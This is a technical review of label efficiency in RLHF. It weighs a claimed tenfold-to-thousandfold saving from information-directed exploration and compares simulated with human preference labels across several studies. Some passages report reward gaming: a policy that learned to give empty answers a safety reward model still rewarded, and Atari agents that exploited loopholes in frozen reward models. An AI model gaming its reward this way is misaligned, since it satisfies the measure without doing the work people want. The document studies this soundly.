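Offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with fewer than 20,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work achieved gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

The comparison was unusually even. All four algorithms had the same starting policy, prompts and simulator, nearly the same number of parameters, and similar update rules. The offline baseline also had the advantage of using its best checkpoint. Because the simulator defines the objective, the differences can't come from one algorithm getting more careful raters. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, calls this local claim the most solid part of the paper, and that seems right.

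The tenfold ratio reflects several differences between information-directed exploration and the baseline, including fresh responses, constant updates and the nudge, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing pairs well. Plain online RLHF shares those features but picks its pairs at random, which makes it a better comparison for judging what the ensemble contributes. It did better than offline RLHF but worse than the full method.

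The label counts also leave out the labels used to develop the algorithms and choose checkpoints. The team developed all four algorithms by trial and error, checking win rates on 1,000 test prompts. A full offline run stored about 20 checkpoints, so choosing the best one took about 20,000 simulated judgments, as many as the exploring algorithm had used for training at the point of the headline comparison. A simulator makes these judgments almost free, but a project with human raters would have to pay for them or tune its methods less thoroughly.

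Other laboratories can't easily repeat the experiment because the prompts come from an internal Google collection and the paper, by its own account, isn't meant to include enough detail for reproduction.

### The projected gain

The thousandfold figure comes from extending two fitted curves. For each algorithm, the team fitted the win rate w after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each algorithm. The win rate is 50% when n equals a and approaches 100% as n grows, more quickly when b is larger.

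Call the coefficients a₁ and b₁ for exploration, and a₀ and b₀ for offline RLHF. Offline RLHF with m labels matches exploration with n labels when

(m/a₀)^(−b₀) = (n/a₁)^(−b₁)

Solving for m gives m = a₀(n/a₁)^(b₁/b₀). The gain in label efficiency is m/n, so

gain = C × n^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

where C is a constant that depends on the coefficients but not on n. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every number of labels. A gain that keeps growing depends entirely on b₁ being larger than b₀.

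The rounded headline figures give the approximate ratio of the exponents, b₁/b₀. From 20,000 to 1 million labels, n grows 50-fold and the gain grows 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. So b₁/b₀ − 1 is log 100 / log 50, or about 1.18, and b₁/b₀ is about 2.2. The table below is illustrative arithmetic, not a result from the paper. It keeps the tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and changes only the ratio.

| b₁/b₀ | Gain at 1 million labels | Offline labels needed to match |
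|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10x | 10 million |
| 1.5 | about 70x | 70 million |
| 2.0 | 500x | 500 million |
| 2.18 | about 1,000x | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | about 3,500x | 3.5 billion |

All five rows are consistent with the tenfold gain at 20,000 labels. They can be distinguished only by the slopes of the curves, and small errors in a win rate change a slope considerably. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both algorithms reach 75% at the matching point, that b₁ is 0.218, and that b₀ is 0.10. Offline RLHF's win rate at 20,000 labels would then have been 68.5%, and the projected gain would be about 1,000x. If that early win rate had instead been 67.0%, which is 1.5 percentage points lower, b₀ would be 0.12 and the projected gain would be about 240x, roughly a quarter as large.

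Errors of that size are common. An average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, although testing every algorithm on the same prompts cancels some of it. Training adds more variation. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) warn in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that repeating their experiments with different random seeds can change win rates on chat benchmarks by three or four points. This arithmetic somewhat overstates the risk, because a fit to many points along a curve is more stable than a slope through two of them. Even so, the projection deserves much less confidence than the measurement.

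The projection also extends far beyond the data. The training set provided 200,000 labels, but the projection assumes that the exploration curve holds for five times as many and the offline curve for 5,000 times as many.

The formula assumes that both algorithms will eventually win every comparison. If offline RLHF levels off at a 90% win rate, no number of offline labels will match a policy above that, and the ratio is undefined. Offline RLHF may improve more slowly than the fitted formula predicts, because at high win rates the formula implies a reward advantage that grows roughly with log n, which is faster than the square-root-log law predicts for pairs chosen without regard to their rewards. A slower offline curve would make the true gain larger than 1,000x, while a slower exploration curve would make it smaller. The available data can't show which is more likely.

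### What one simulator can't check

An algorithm that learns a simulator's preferences ten times faster also learns the simulator's mistakes that much faster, and both raise its win rate when that rate is measured with the same simulator.

In an extreme case, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Random Is Hard to Beat*) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with labels from Beaver-7B, a reward model designed for safety. The policy's average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 training steps, and after 500 steps all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver-7B still gave the policy a win rate above 70%, presumably because an empty response to a dangerous question does no harm.

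Nothing suggests that the Gemini simulator failed so badly. Asghari and colleagues print a few responses, including some to a math problem whose answer a reader can check. A person walking at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h would have gone 20 km farther, and the problem is to find how far the person actually walked. The offline policy's response contained an algebra mistake and rejected all the options, while the exploring policy's response gave the right answer, 50 km. But the team chose its examples to be simple and extreme, so they can't replace a human evaluation of the 1,000 final prompts.

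The paper's argument that the saving would transfer to human raters depends on the simulator's size. A much larger model's choices should be harder to copy, but that doesn't show that people would make the same choices. Beaver-7B was also larger than the policy trained against it, and that policy still learned to say nothing.

No later test appears to have used people to label the pairs and judge the policies. The Weekly Salt's review raises the same two reservations, that the 1,000x figure is an extrapolation and that the whole study depends on one simulator. The reviewer doubts that the scaling law would hold with real annotators, other mixes of prompts or stronger base models.

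### Who labeled and who judged in other studies

Most other recent work on saving labels has also used software for both jobs. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the Google DeepMind team's earlier study, improved the reward model but left the language model unchanged. Xie and colleagues add a bonus to DPO that encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes that bonus larger where past comparisons are sparse. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for choosing pairs from a pool of responses by 30 language models.

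Two other studies don't use a language model as the policy. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) ranks abstract items, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) learns rewards for simulated control tasks.

| Study | Who gave the labels | Who or what judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
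| *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* | A reward model | The same reward model | High performance with far fewer labels |
| Xie and colleagues | An 8-billion-parameter preference model | Chat and academic benchmarks | Similar to a model trained from four times as many responses |
| Zhang and colleagues | An 8-billion-parameter reward model | The same reward model, plus public benchmarks | Higher scores after the same number of rounds |
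| Melikidze and colleagues | A model judge | Public benchmarks | As little as one-sixth of the data, but only with some selection rules |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models or GPT-5 models | The labeler itself, plus benchmarks of general ability | No consistent gain over random choice |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | A formula with random noise | Correlation with known values | About 86% fewer comparisons |
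| Zhou and Biyik | A programmed oracle, and crowd workers in one test | Preference prediction and task performance | As efficient as rival methods or better with the oracle |

These savings are not all measured in the same unit. Xie and colleagues' factor of four is a saving in generated responses. Their method generated two responses per prompt, while the pipeline behind the comparison model generated eight and kept the best and worst. With equal data, their method scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two automatic chat benchmarks, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for ordinary DPO. Both differences are smaller than the three or four points that a change of seed can produce.

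Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that an exploration bonus does more than raise scores from the reward model that supplied the labels. When that reward model also did the scoring, their method beat ordinary DPO by only 1.6 points on each of two sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, it led by 5.4 points. They also tested the method on programming problems, where the program that passed more test cases was labeled the better one. These labels measure the programs directly, so they don't need to be checked against human judgment. Their policy solved 62.5% of easy problems, compared with 57.6% for DPO.

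Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulation is the furthest from real feedback. They gave 100 items values drawn from a normal distribution and generated wins, losses and ties from a formula. Their best method pairs items in rounds, as in a chess tournament, and favors pairs with nearly even odds. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat the result this method reached with fewer than 2,500. That saving applies to ranking a short list, whereas a reward model has to score responses it has never seen.

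### When exploration should help

Theory gives a reason to expect large gains from exploration in some situations. Xie and colleagues prove that just sampling from the current policy can be very inefficient. In their example, there are two possible responses, and the starting policy almost never gives the better one. Online DPO may then fail to find a good policy for as many as ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. This is about 260 rounds when β = 0.02 and about 134,000 when β = 0.01.

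*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that a bonus for uncertainty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose there is one good response and two bad ones, and the algorithm's estimates of how each bad response compares with the good one are uncertain. One existing method samples the two bad responses and compares them with each other. The resulting label gives no information about how either compares with the good response, so the uncertainty remains and the algorithm repeats its mistake.

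Xie and colleagues' algorithm always compares a new response with one from the starting policy, which can fail for a different reason. If the starting policy's response is nearly always terrible, the new one nearly always wins, and the algorithm can't learn which of two good responses is better. Li and Yan therefore compare responses from the two most recent policies. Their proofs, like Xie and colleagues', assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They also concern worst cases, so they don't show how often this problem arises with modern language models.

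### When random choice does as well

Oh and colleagues' experiments suggest that choosing pairs actively may not often beat choosing them at random. They used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and compared random choice with an active method. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. It had no consistent advantage. When a strong reward model labeled the pairs for one 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained to be harmless, the win rates were 61.5% with active choice and 60.9% with random choice. When GPT-5-mini labeled them, random choice won clearly, by 85.1% to 66.4%. Each round of active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection.

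Their explanation is that a well-trained language model already produces varied and reasonable responses, so a random pair is usually informative enough. Active selection did help with stability. Gemma-2B kept its general abilities with actively chosen pairs in the settings where it sometimes collapsed with random ones. The team tested only one active method, which is quite different from the ensemble rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, so these results don't directly test the tenfold gain.

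Melikidze and colleagues come closer to such a test because one of their rules, InfoMax, also selects the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain. They estimated uncertainty with an ensemble, as Asghari and colleagues did, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the selected pairs. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Average of four benchmarks after DPO | Reward model benchmark |
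|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DeltaUCB (largest plausible quality gap) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (large model's response over small model's) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax did worse than random choice for training a policy. Its small lead for training a reward model fell just short of the 0.02 that the team treats as significant. Rules for choosing pairs with a large gap in quality did much better. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

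This doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepMind result. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs that the rule selects, so the policy learns little when the two responses are similar. Asghari and colleagues use uncertain pairs to train a reward model, then use that model to choose high-reward and low-reward responses for training the policy. Their system may therefore learn from uncertain pairs while still training the policy on clear contrasts. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by swapping the selection rules between the two systems.

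The last row of the table, DeltaQwen, poses the biggest problem for label efficiency as a measure. DeltaQwen uses no preference labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It had the highest average score after DPO. If a method can score this well without preference labels, a large label saving on the same benchmarks doesn't show that a method has learned people's preferences more quickly. DeltaQwen did much worse on the reward model benchmark, and its lead also disappeared with two alternatives to DPO.

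Zhou and Biyik provide a rare comparison with human labels. Like the other active methods, their algorithm tracks the reward model's uncertainty and requests the label with the greatest expected information. In most of their experiments, the labels come from an oracle that knows the task's true reward. When they used labels from crowd workers instead, none of the active methods they tested beat the same method with random pairs. The tasks involved controlling simulated bodies, so the result may not extend to language models. Noise in the human labels is one possible reason the active methods had no advantage. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which studies another selection method for language models, notes that different active methods should perform about equally well on very noisy datasets.

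## What carried over when the same methods were run on simulated and on human labels?

AlpacaFarm (Dubois et al.) is the most direct test of transfer because it ran the same methods through a fully simulated pipeline and a fully human one. Most other comparisons use humans in only one of the simulator's two roles, labeler or judge. This limits what they can show, but some cover questions AlpacaFarm leaves out, including how many human labels a simulated label is worth.

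### The same methods in two pipelines

Both AlpacaFarm pipelines started from the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that the team had trained on 10,000 example responses. This policy wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. In the human pipeline, crowd workers chose the better response in each pair and later judged the finished policies. The team kept 16 of 34 applicants, and each of the 16 had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The labels cost $3,000, and judging each finished policy cost another $242.

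In the simulated pipeline, a pool of 13 simulated annotators both labeled the training data and judged the methods. Each annotator was an OpenAI model (GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003) with its own prompt. The team flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They did not flip the judge's labels, because random flips would blur the win rates without changing the ranking of the methods.

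The table shows win rates against Davinci003 on 805 instructions and each policy's gain over the starting policy in percentage points. Expert iteration collects best-of-n responses and trains the policy to imitate them. Binary FeedME uses no reward model and trains the policy to imitate the preferred response in each pair.

| Policy | Win rate, all simulated | Win rate, all human | Gain, all simulated | Gain, all human |
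|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | −0.1 | −6.4 |
| Starting policy | 36.7% | 44.3% | | |

The four methods finished in the same order in both pipelines. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the pipelines, where 1 means identical orderings. That figure includes four models they didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. For those models, only the judge differed between the pipelines, so they test the simulated judge but not the simulated labels. Without them, the correlation is 0.94.

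Even the lower figure covers six systems, two of which used no preference labels: the starting policy and a version trained on 52,000 example responses. That leaves four methods as evidence that simulated labels rank learning methods correctly, and four methods would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. The simulated gap between PPO and best-of-1024 was only 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points on each win rate, so a repeat of the simulation might have reversed them. The result is encouraging but much weaker than a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

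The win rates themselves transferred less well. The simulated pipeline gave all five policies in the table lower win rates than the human one did, by 1 to 8 points. For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the simulated judge's win rates were about nine points too high. People rated the PPO policy slightly above ChatGPT (55.1% to 52.9%), while the simulated judge put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. Two biases may have contributed. Both people and simulated annotators tended to favor long responses, and the team had asked ChatGPT for short ones. The simulated annotators also favored responses from the model they were built on.

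Gains over the starting policy are a fairer comparison because they cancel any error that affects all the policies equally. PPO's gain was nearly the same in both pipelines. Binary FeedME appeared harmless in simulation but scored more than six points below the starting policy in the human pipeline. The standard errors are large enough that this difference is only suggestive.

### High agreement, wrong curve

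AlpacaFarm's most useful result comes from a simulator that failed. It replaced the noisy pool with GPT-4 using a single prompt, which produced labels that varied much less. On individual labels, this simulator did about as well as a person, matching the majority vote of three people about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single person. The best single prompt reached 68%.

Dubois and colleagues then optimized policies for longer and longer against reward models trained on each kind of label. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell, the usual sign of overoptimization. Labels from the noisy pool produced the same pattern. With single-prompt GPT-4 labels, and GPT-4 as the judge, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 finished well above PPO. People had ranked PPO higher. With human labels, drawing 1,024 responses was also no better than drawing 16; both had a human win rate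 of about 51%. An experimenter who trusted the single-prompt GPT-4 labels would have picked the wrong method and optimized far too long.

GPT-4 labeled more consistently than humans did. The team measured inconsistency by checking how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Rate of disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, single prompt | 0.10 |
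| Pool of 13, no flips | 0.26 |
| Crowd workers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, 25% flipped | 0.43 |

The random label flips accounted for most of the overoptimization, probably because noisy labels train a less accurate reward model, which is easier to exploit. When the team trained reward models on the pool's labels without the flips, win rates kept rising with more draws, even though the labels still came from varied prompts and models.

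The matching curves are less impressive as a prediction because human results had already influenced the simulator's design. It includes noise because simulators without it behaved differently from people. The noise level also suits one group of crowd workers. For a more consistent group, flipping 25% of labels might be too much, and the simulator would then exaggerate the danger of overoptimization.

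Training settings didn't transfer reliably either. Dubois and colleagues chose a KL penalty for PPO that was ten times stronger with human labels (0.02) than with simulated ones (0.002). They attribute such shifts to the scale of the rewards. A reward model trained on noisier labels usually gives smaller differences in reward, so the same penalty restrains the policy more. A method tuned in simulation may therefore need to be tuned again with human labels.

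### Forecasting a result and training a policy

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge PPO policies trained on simulated labels. This tests something different from the two-pipeline comparison, because people supplied only the evaluations.

| Labels used for PPO | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 44% |
| Noisy pool | 43% |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 50% |
| Crowd workers | 55% |

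Although the noisy pool was the better simulator, its labels were worse for training a policy. The simulated judge measured a ten-point improvement from PPO on the pool's labels, but people saw no improvement. When the team reran PPO with human labels, people saw a gain of about eleven points. The simulation therefore correctly predicted how well PPO would work with human labels, but greatly overstated the improvement in the policy trained on simulated labels.

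This is an example of the problem with using one simulator for both labeling and scoring. The simulated score was useful only as a prediction of another experiment's result, and the team had to run that experiment to check the prediction.

The match between AlpacaFarm's simulated and human pipelines doesn't show whether a label-efficiency ratio measured in simulation would hold with human raters. Every method learned from the same 10,000 comparisons, and AlpacaFarm didn't test more or fewer. All the preference labels were collected before optimization began, on responses from the starting policy. The match therefore doesn't cover methods that request labels on the policy's latest responses, such as the information-directed exploration behind the thousandfold projection. The instructions were also fairly simple, with no follow-up questions, and all the trained policies started from the same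 7-billion-parameter model.

### How many human labels equal one simulated label?

Two older experiments varied the number of labels, though with games and simulated robots instead of language models. In both, the simulated labels came from an oracle that compared clips by the task's true reward.

On most of their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. They compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, so at the low end the human labels were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones. Human labels did better on one task, controlling a four-legged body called Ant. The instructions had asked raters to prefer clips in which the body was "standing upright", and this helped the agent learn to move.

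The Atari results varied even more. On most of the seven games, 5,500 human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and they often performed about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. But in Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because raters found the short clips confusing. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score.

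So even for a single method, the number of human labels needed to match one synthetic label varied by task, and in Q*bert no number of human labels the team tried was enough. These results give little reason to assume that this number would be the same for two competing methods, as it must be for a label-efficiency ratio to carry over to human labels. The results are also rough, because each human curve comes from one run, while the synthetic curves average three or five. One of the researchers did the labeling for two of the robot tasks.

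Christiano's team also compared choosing pairs at random with choosing pairs on which its reward models disagreed, an early form of active selection. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. But the comparison used only synthetic labels, so it can't show whether the choice of pairs matters more or less when people provide the labels.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave the agent recordings of an expert player as well as preference labels. They ran this method on nine games with 6,800 and 3,400 labels, from human contractors and from a simulated oracle. The agent performed similarly with human and simulated labels in most games. With human labels, it performed better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

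Pong is the most informative case for label efficiency. The agent mastered the game with very few synthetic labels in every setup, but doubling the number of human labels from 3,400 to 6,800 significantly improved its performance. A researcher who had tested only synthetic labels would have concluded that extra labels for Pong would not help.

Ibarz and colleagues separated two reasons why human labels did worse, one of which was labeling error. Their contractors mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs, so the team added random errors to the oracle's labels to see how much this mattered. Errors at that rate had little effect on performance in most games but seriously hurt it in Montezuma's Revenge.

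The other reason was that the contractors wanted something different from a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalize dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because it could then score an easy hit when play restarted. More labels would convey the contractors' goal more accurately but wouldn't remove this difference.

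The schedule may have put the human labels at a further disadvantage. The oracle labeled new clips after every round of training, while the contractors' labels arrived about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. Each condition also had only one run with human labels, compared with three with synthetic labels.

### Near-equal results until the labels stopped

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged body to stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of clips, and their majority vote became the human label. The synthetic labels came from the hand-written reward for each task.

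Labels arrived in ten rounds of 100, the last after 190,000 training steps. Training then continued to 500,000 steps with no new labels. The table scores each policy relative to one trained directly on the task's reward, which would score 1.00. The first column of scores comes from a separate measurement after one round of labels.

| Task | Labels | After one round | Steps 0–190,000 | Steps 190,000–500,000 |
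|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Human | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walk | Human | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Synthetic | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | Human | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Synthetic and human labels gave almost the same results until the last round of labeling. After that, the policies trained on synthetic labels did better on all three tasks, with by far the largest gap on standing. An experimenter who stopped at 190,000 steps would have concluded that synthetic labels were an excellent substitute for human ones.

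After the first round, human labels gave better results than the oracle's on every task. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because people and the oracle had labeled the same clips, whereas in later rounds each policy produced its own. The body's movements in those first clips were mostly random. People often called a pair a tie, while the oracle always named a winner, however small the difference in reward. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the weaker human preferences were better for training.

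They attribute the late gap to the difficulty of the judgments. Once most clips look roughly right, people may struggle to tell which is closer to the target, whereas the oracle can still compare rewards. But the raters agreed with one another more in the last round than in the first, which complicates this explanation.

A second possibility is that the late gap reflects how well each reward model held up without fresh labels. The gap opened just as the reward models stopped learning, and the policies then trained against them for another 310,000 steps. Ibarz and colleagues had found that when they froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them, performance collapsed in three of the nine games. The agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward and lowered the true score. Metcalf and colleagues didn't run a version in which the human labels continued,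 so their study can't separate the two explanations.

Agreement on individual pairs was a poor guide to how much performance differed between human and synthetic labels. In the first round, the two sets of labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and only 58% for running. Yet running had the smallest difference in performance.

Metcalf and colleagues scored every policy with the same reward that had produced the synthetic labels, and Christiano's and Ibarz's teams did much the same. A policy that learned exactly what people wanted would therefore lose points wherever people and the reward disagreed. The "walk" that the body learned from human labels was a run, with both feet leaving the ground, and it still scored 0.80. No panel of people judged the finished policies, so the late gap shows that policies trained on human labels learned the programmed reward less well, but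 not that people would have preferred the policies trained on synthetic labels.

The human labels were also unusually good, since each of the 1,000 labels per task was based on 50 votes. Most RLHF projects can't afford that many. Labels based on a single vote would be much noisier, so the close match during the first 190,000 steps may not hold for them.

### Human judges for both policies

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google avoided the scoring problem by having people judge policies trained on both kinds of label. They used PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model, to relabel existing sets of human comparisons. They then trained one reward model on the model's labels and another on the original human labels, and used each to train a small PaLM 2 policy. The first two rows of the table give win rates against the starting policy, and the last row gives the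 share of responses that people rated harmless.

| Task | Model's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. When raters compared the two trained policies directly, each won about half the time. On harmlessness, the policy trained on the model's labels did significantly better. The starting policy's harmless rate was 64%. This rate does not measure helpfulness, so an evasive answer counts as much as a useful one.

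Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting policy, which could have influenced the raters. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates for summarization fell to 59% and 61%, so the policies' advantage over the starting policy was smaller than it first appeared. The two kinds of label still performed about equally.

AlpacaFarm found a five-point advantage for human labels over GPT-4's, and the choice of judges may explain part of the difference. In AlpacaFarm, the same group of crowd workers supplied the labels and judged the policies, so training on human labels meant training on the judges' preferences. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier, and new raters judged the results, so the labels were only a substitute for the judges' preferences.

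The reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better than those trained on simulated labels on all three tasks (79.3% versus 74.2% for summarization and 76.0% versus 67.8% for helpful dialogue), but they didn't produce better policies. One weakness of the design is that a language model helped choose the final checkpoints for both policies, alongside a manual check of about a dozen examples.

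Lee and colleagues tested whether a model's labels can replace human labels in building a product, and found that they can for summarization and helpful dialogue. They used one training method throughout and didn't compare different amounts of data, so their result doesn't show that simulated labels would rank several methods correctly or predict how many human labels each method needs.

### Simulators that play the user

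Language models also replace people in tests of AI agents, where their errors can change the test itself. A labeler chooses between two finished responses, so a wrong choice leaves the responses unchanged. A simulated user writes half of the conversation, and each later message builds on its errors. For example, if it reveals too much in its first message, the agent never faces the harder problem of asking for what it needs.

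Two 2026 studies measured these errors on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer and updates a database, which a program checks at the end. The agents weren't learning from the conversations, so the results are about using simulators for testing and are only indirect evidence about training labels.

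Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on as many as 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human behavior made it look worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following the task instructions.

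Simulated customers were easier to deal with than human ones. They tended to volunteer details such as names and order numbers at once, and they complained less when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The team used these findings to write a prompt meant to make GPT-5-mini more realistic. Some features moved closer to human behavior, but the model's overall similarity score on a 50-task trial fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

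The simulators were unreliable as raters too. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more humanlike than the participants did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The program that checks the database applies a hand-written rule consistently, but that doesn't make it a measure of what users want. Participants considered 70.6% of its failures to be successes, and 33% of its passes to be failures or only partial successes.

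Results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated user.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The spread is almost nine points. If two laboratories used different simulated customers, a weaker agent could easily appear to beat a stronger one. The spread may arise partly because newer models saw the benchmark's tasks in training.

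Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a subset of 18 tasks. These tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from those the agent always failed with a simulated GPT-4o customer to those it always completed, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated and human success rates differed by about 15 points on average at each level, but these differences partly canceled out in the overall average. With people, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, where its simulated success rate was 0%, and on 39.0% of attempts at tasks where its simulated rate was 60%.

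Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. The team sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each, and an agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Such tasks would look easier when repeated, whether a person or a simulator played the customer. This can explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks, but probably not the entire rise from zero to 30.8%.

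The human success rate also varied by dialect. Among American participants, it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulated user that matched the American average exactly would still be wrong about both groups. The simulator's errors were larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Both studies had people talk to only one agent, so neither shows whether simulated users rank several agents correctly. AlpacaFarm's ranking of methods carried over to human labels even though its win rates were off by several points, and simulated users could likewise rank agents correctly while getting their scores wrong. The nine-point spread suggests that rankings are reliable only when every agent is tested with the same simulated user.

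### The comparisons side by side

None of these experiments compared how many human labels two competing methods needed, so the table has no label-efficiency ratio.

| Study | Simulator | What transferred | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 13 prompted models, 25% of labels flipped | Order of four methods; rise and fall of win rates; size of PPO's gain | Win rates; strength of the KL penalty; the simulated policy's apparent gain |
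| Dubois and colleagues | GPT-4 with one prompt | Agreement on single labels; some improvement in human win rate | Overoptimization; order of PPO and best-of-1024 |
| Christiano and colleagues | True task reward | Successful learning on most tasks | A stable exchange rate between human and synthetic labels |
| Ibarz and colleagues | True game score | Similar performance in most games | Performance in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge; the small number of labels needed for Pong |
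| Metcalf and colleagues | True task reward | Performance up to the last round of labels | Performance after the last round; results after the first round |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large | Human win rates for summarization and helpful dialogue | Harmless rate, which was higher with the model's labels; reward model accuracy |
| Zhou and colleagues | 31 models playing customers | Some features of user behavior | Agent's success rate; ratings of the conversation |
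| Seshadri and colleagues | Four models playing customers | Rough average success rate with American participants | Success at each level of difficulty; accuracy across dialects |

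## How do people's choices differ from a simulator's, and how does that change the number of labels needed?

A reward model scores two responses separately, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a label. A person reads the responses in some order, decides what the question means, compares the responses and chooses one. Some parts of this process only add noise to the labels, while the rest change what the labels measure.

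*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) builds several of these human faults into a simulator. The benchmark uses simulated robots, and its basic teacher always prefers the clip with more reward. Each variant changes that teacher in one way.

| Teacher | Departure from perfect labels |
|---|---|
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Stoc | Samples its answer from the Bradley–Terry probability |
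| Myopic | Gives each step of a clip 10% less weight than the step after it |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Answers "equal" when the rewards are close |

B-Pref tested two learning algorithms, and both coped fairly well with skipped and equal answers. On a four-legged walking task, those answers were even more useful than perfect labels. Wrong answers, from Mistake or Stoc, often led to poor performance. But the researchers chose the size of each fault instead of measuring it in people, so B-Pref can show which faults an algorithm tolerates, but finding out how common those faults are requires human data.

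### What a slip costs

Suppose a rater would pick response A with probability p, and a slip then reverses the label with probability ε. The recorded label favors A with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

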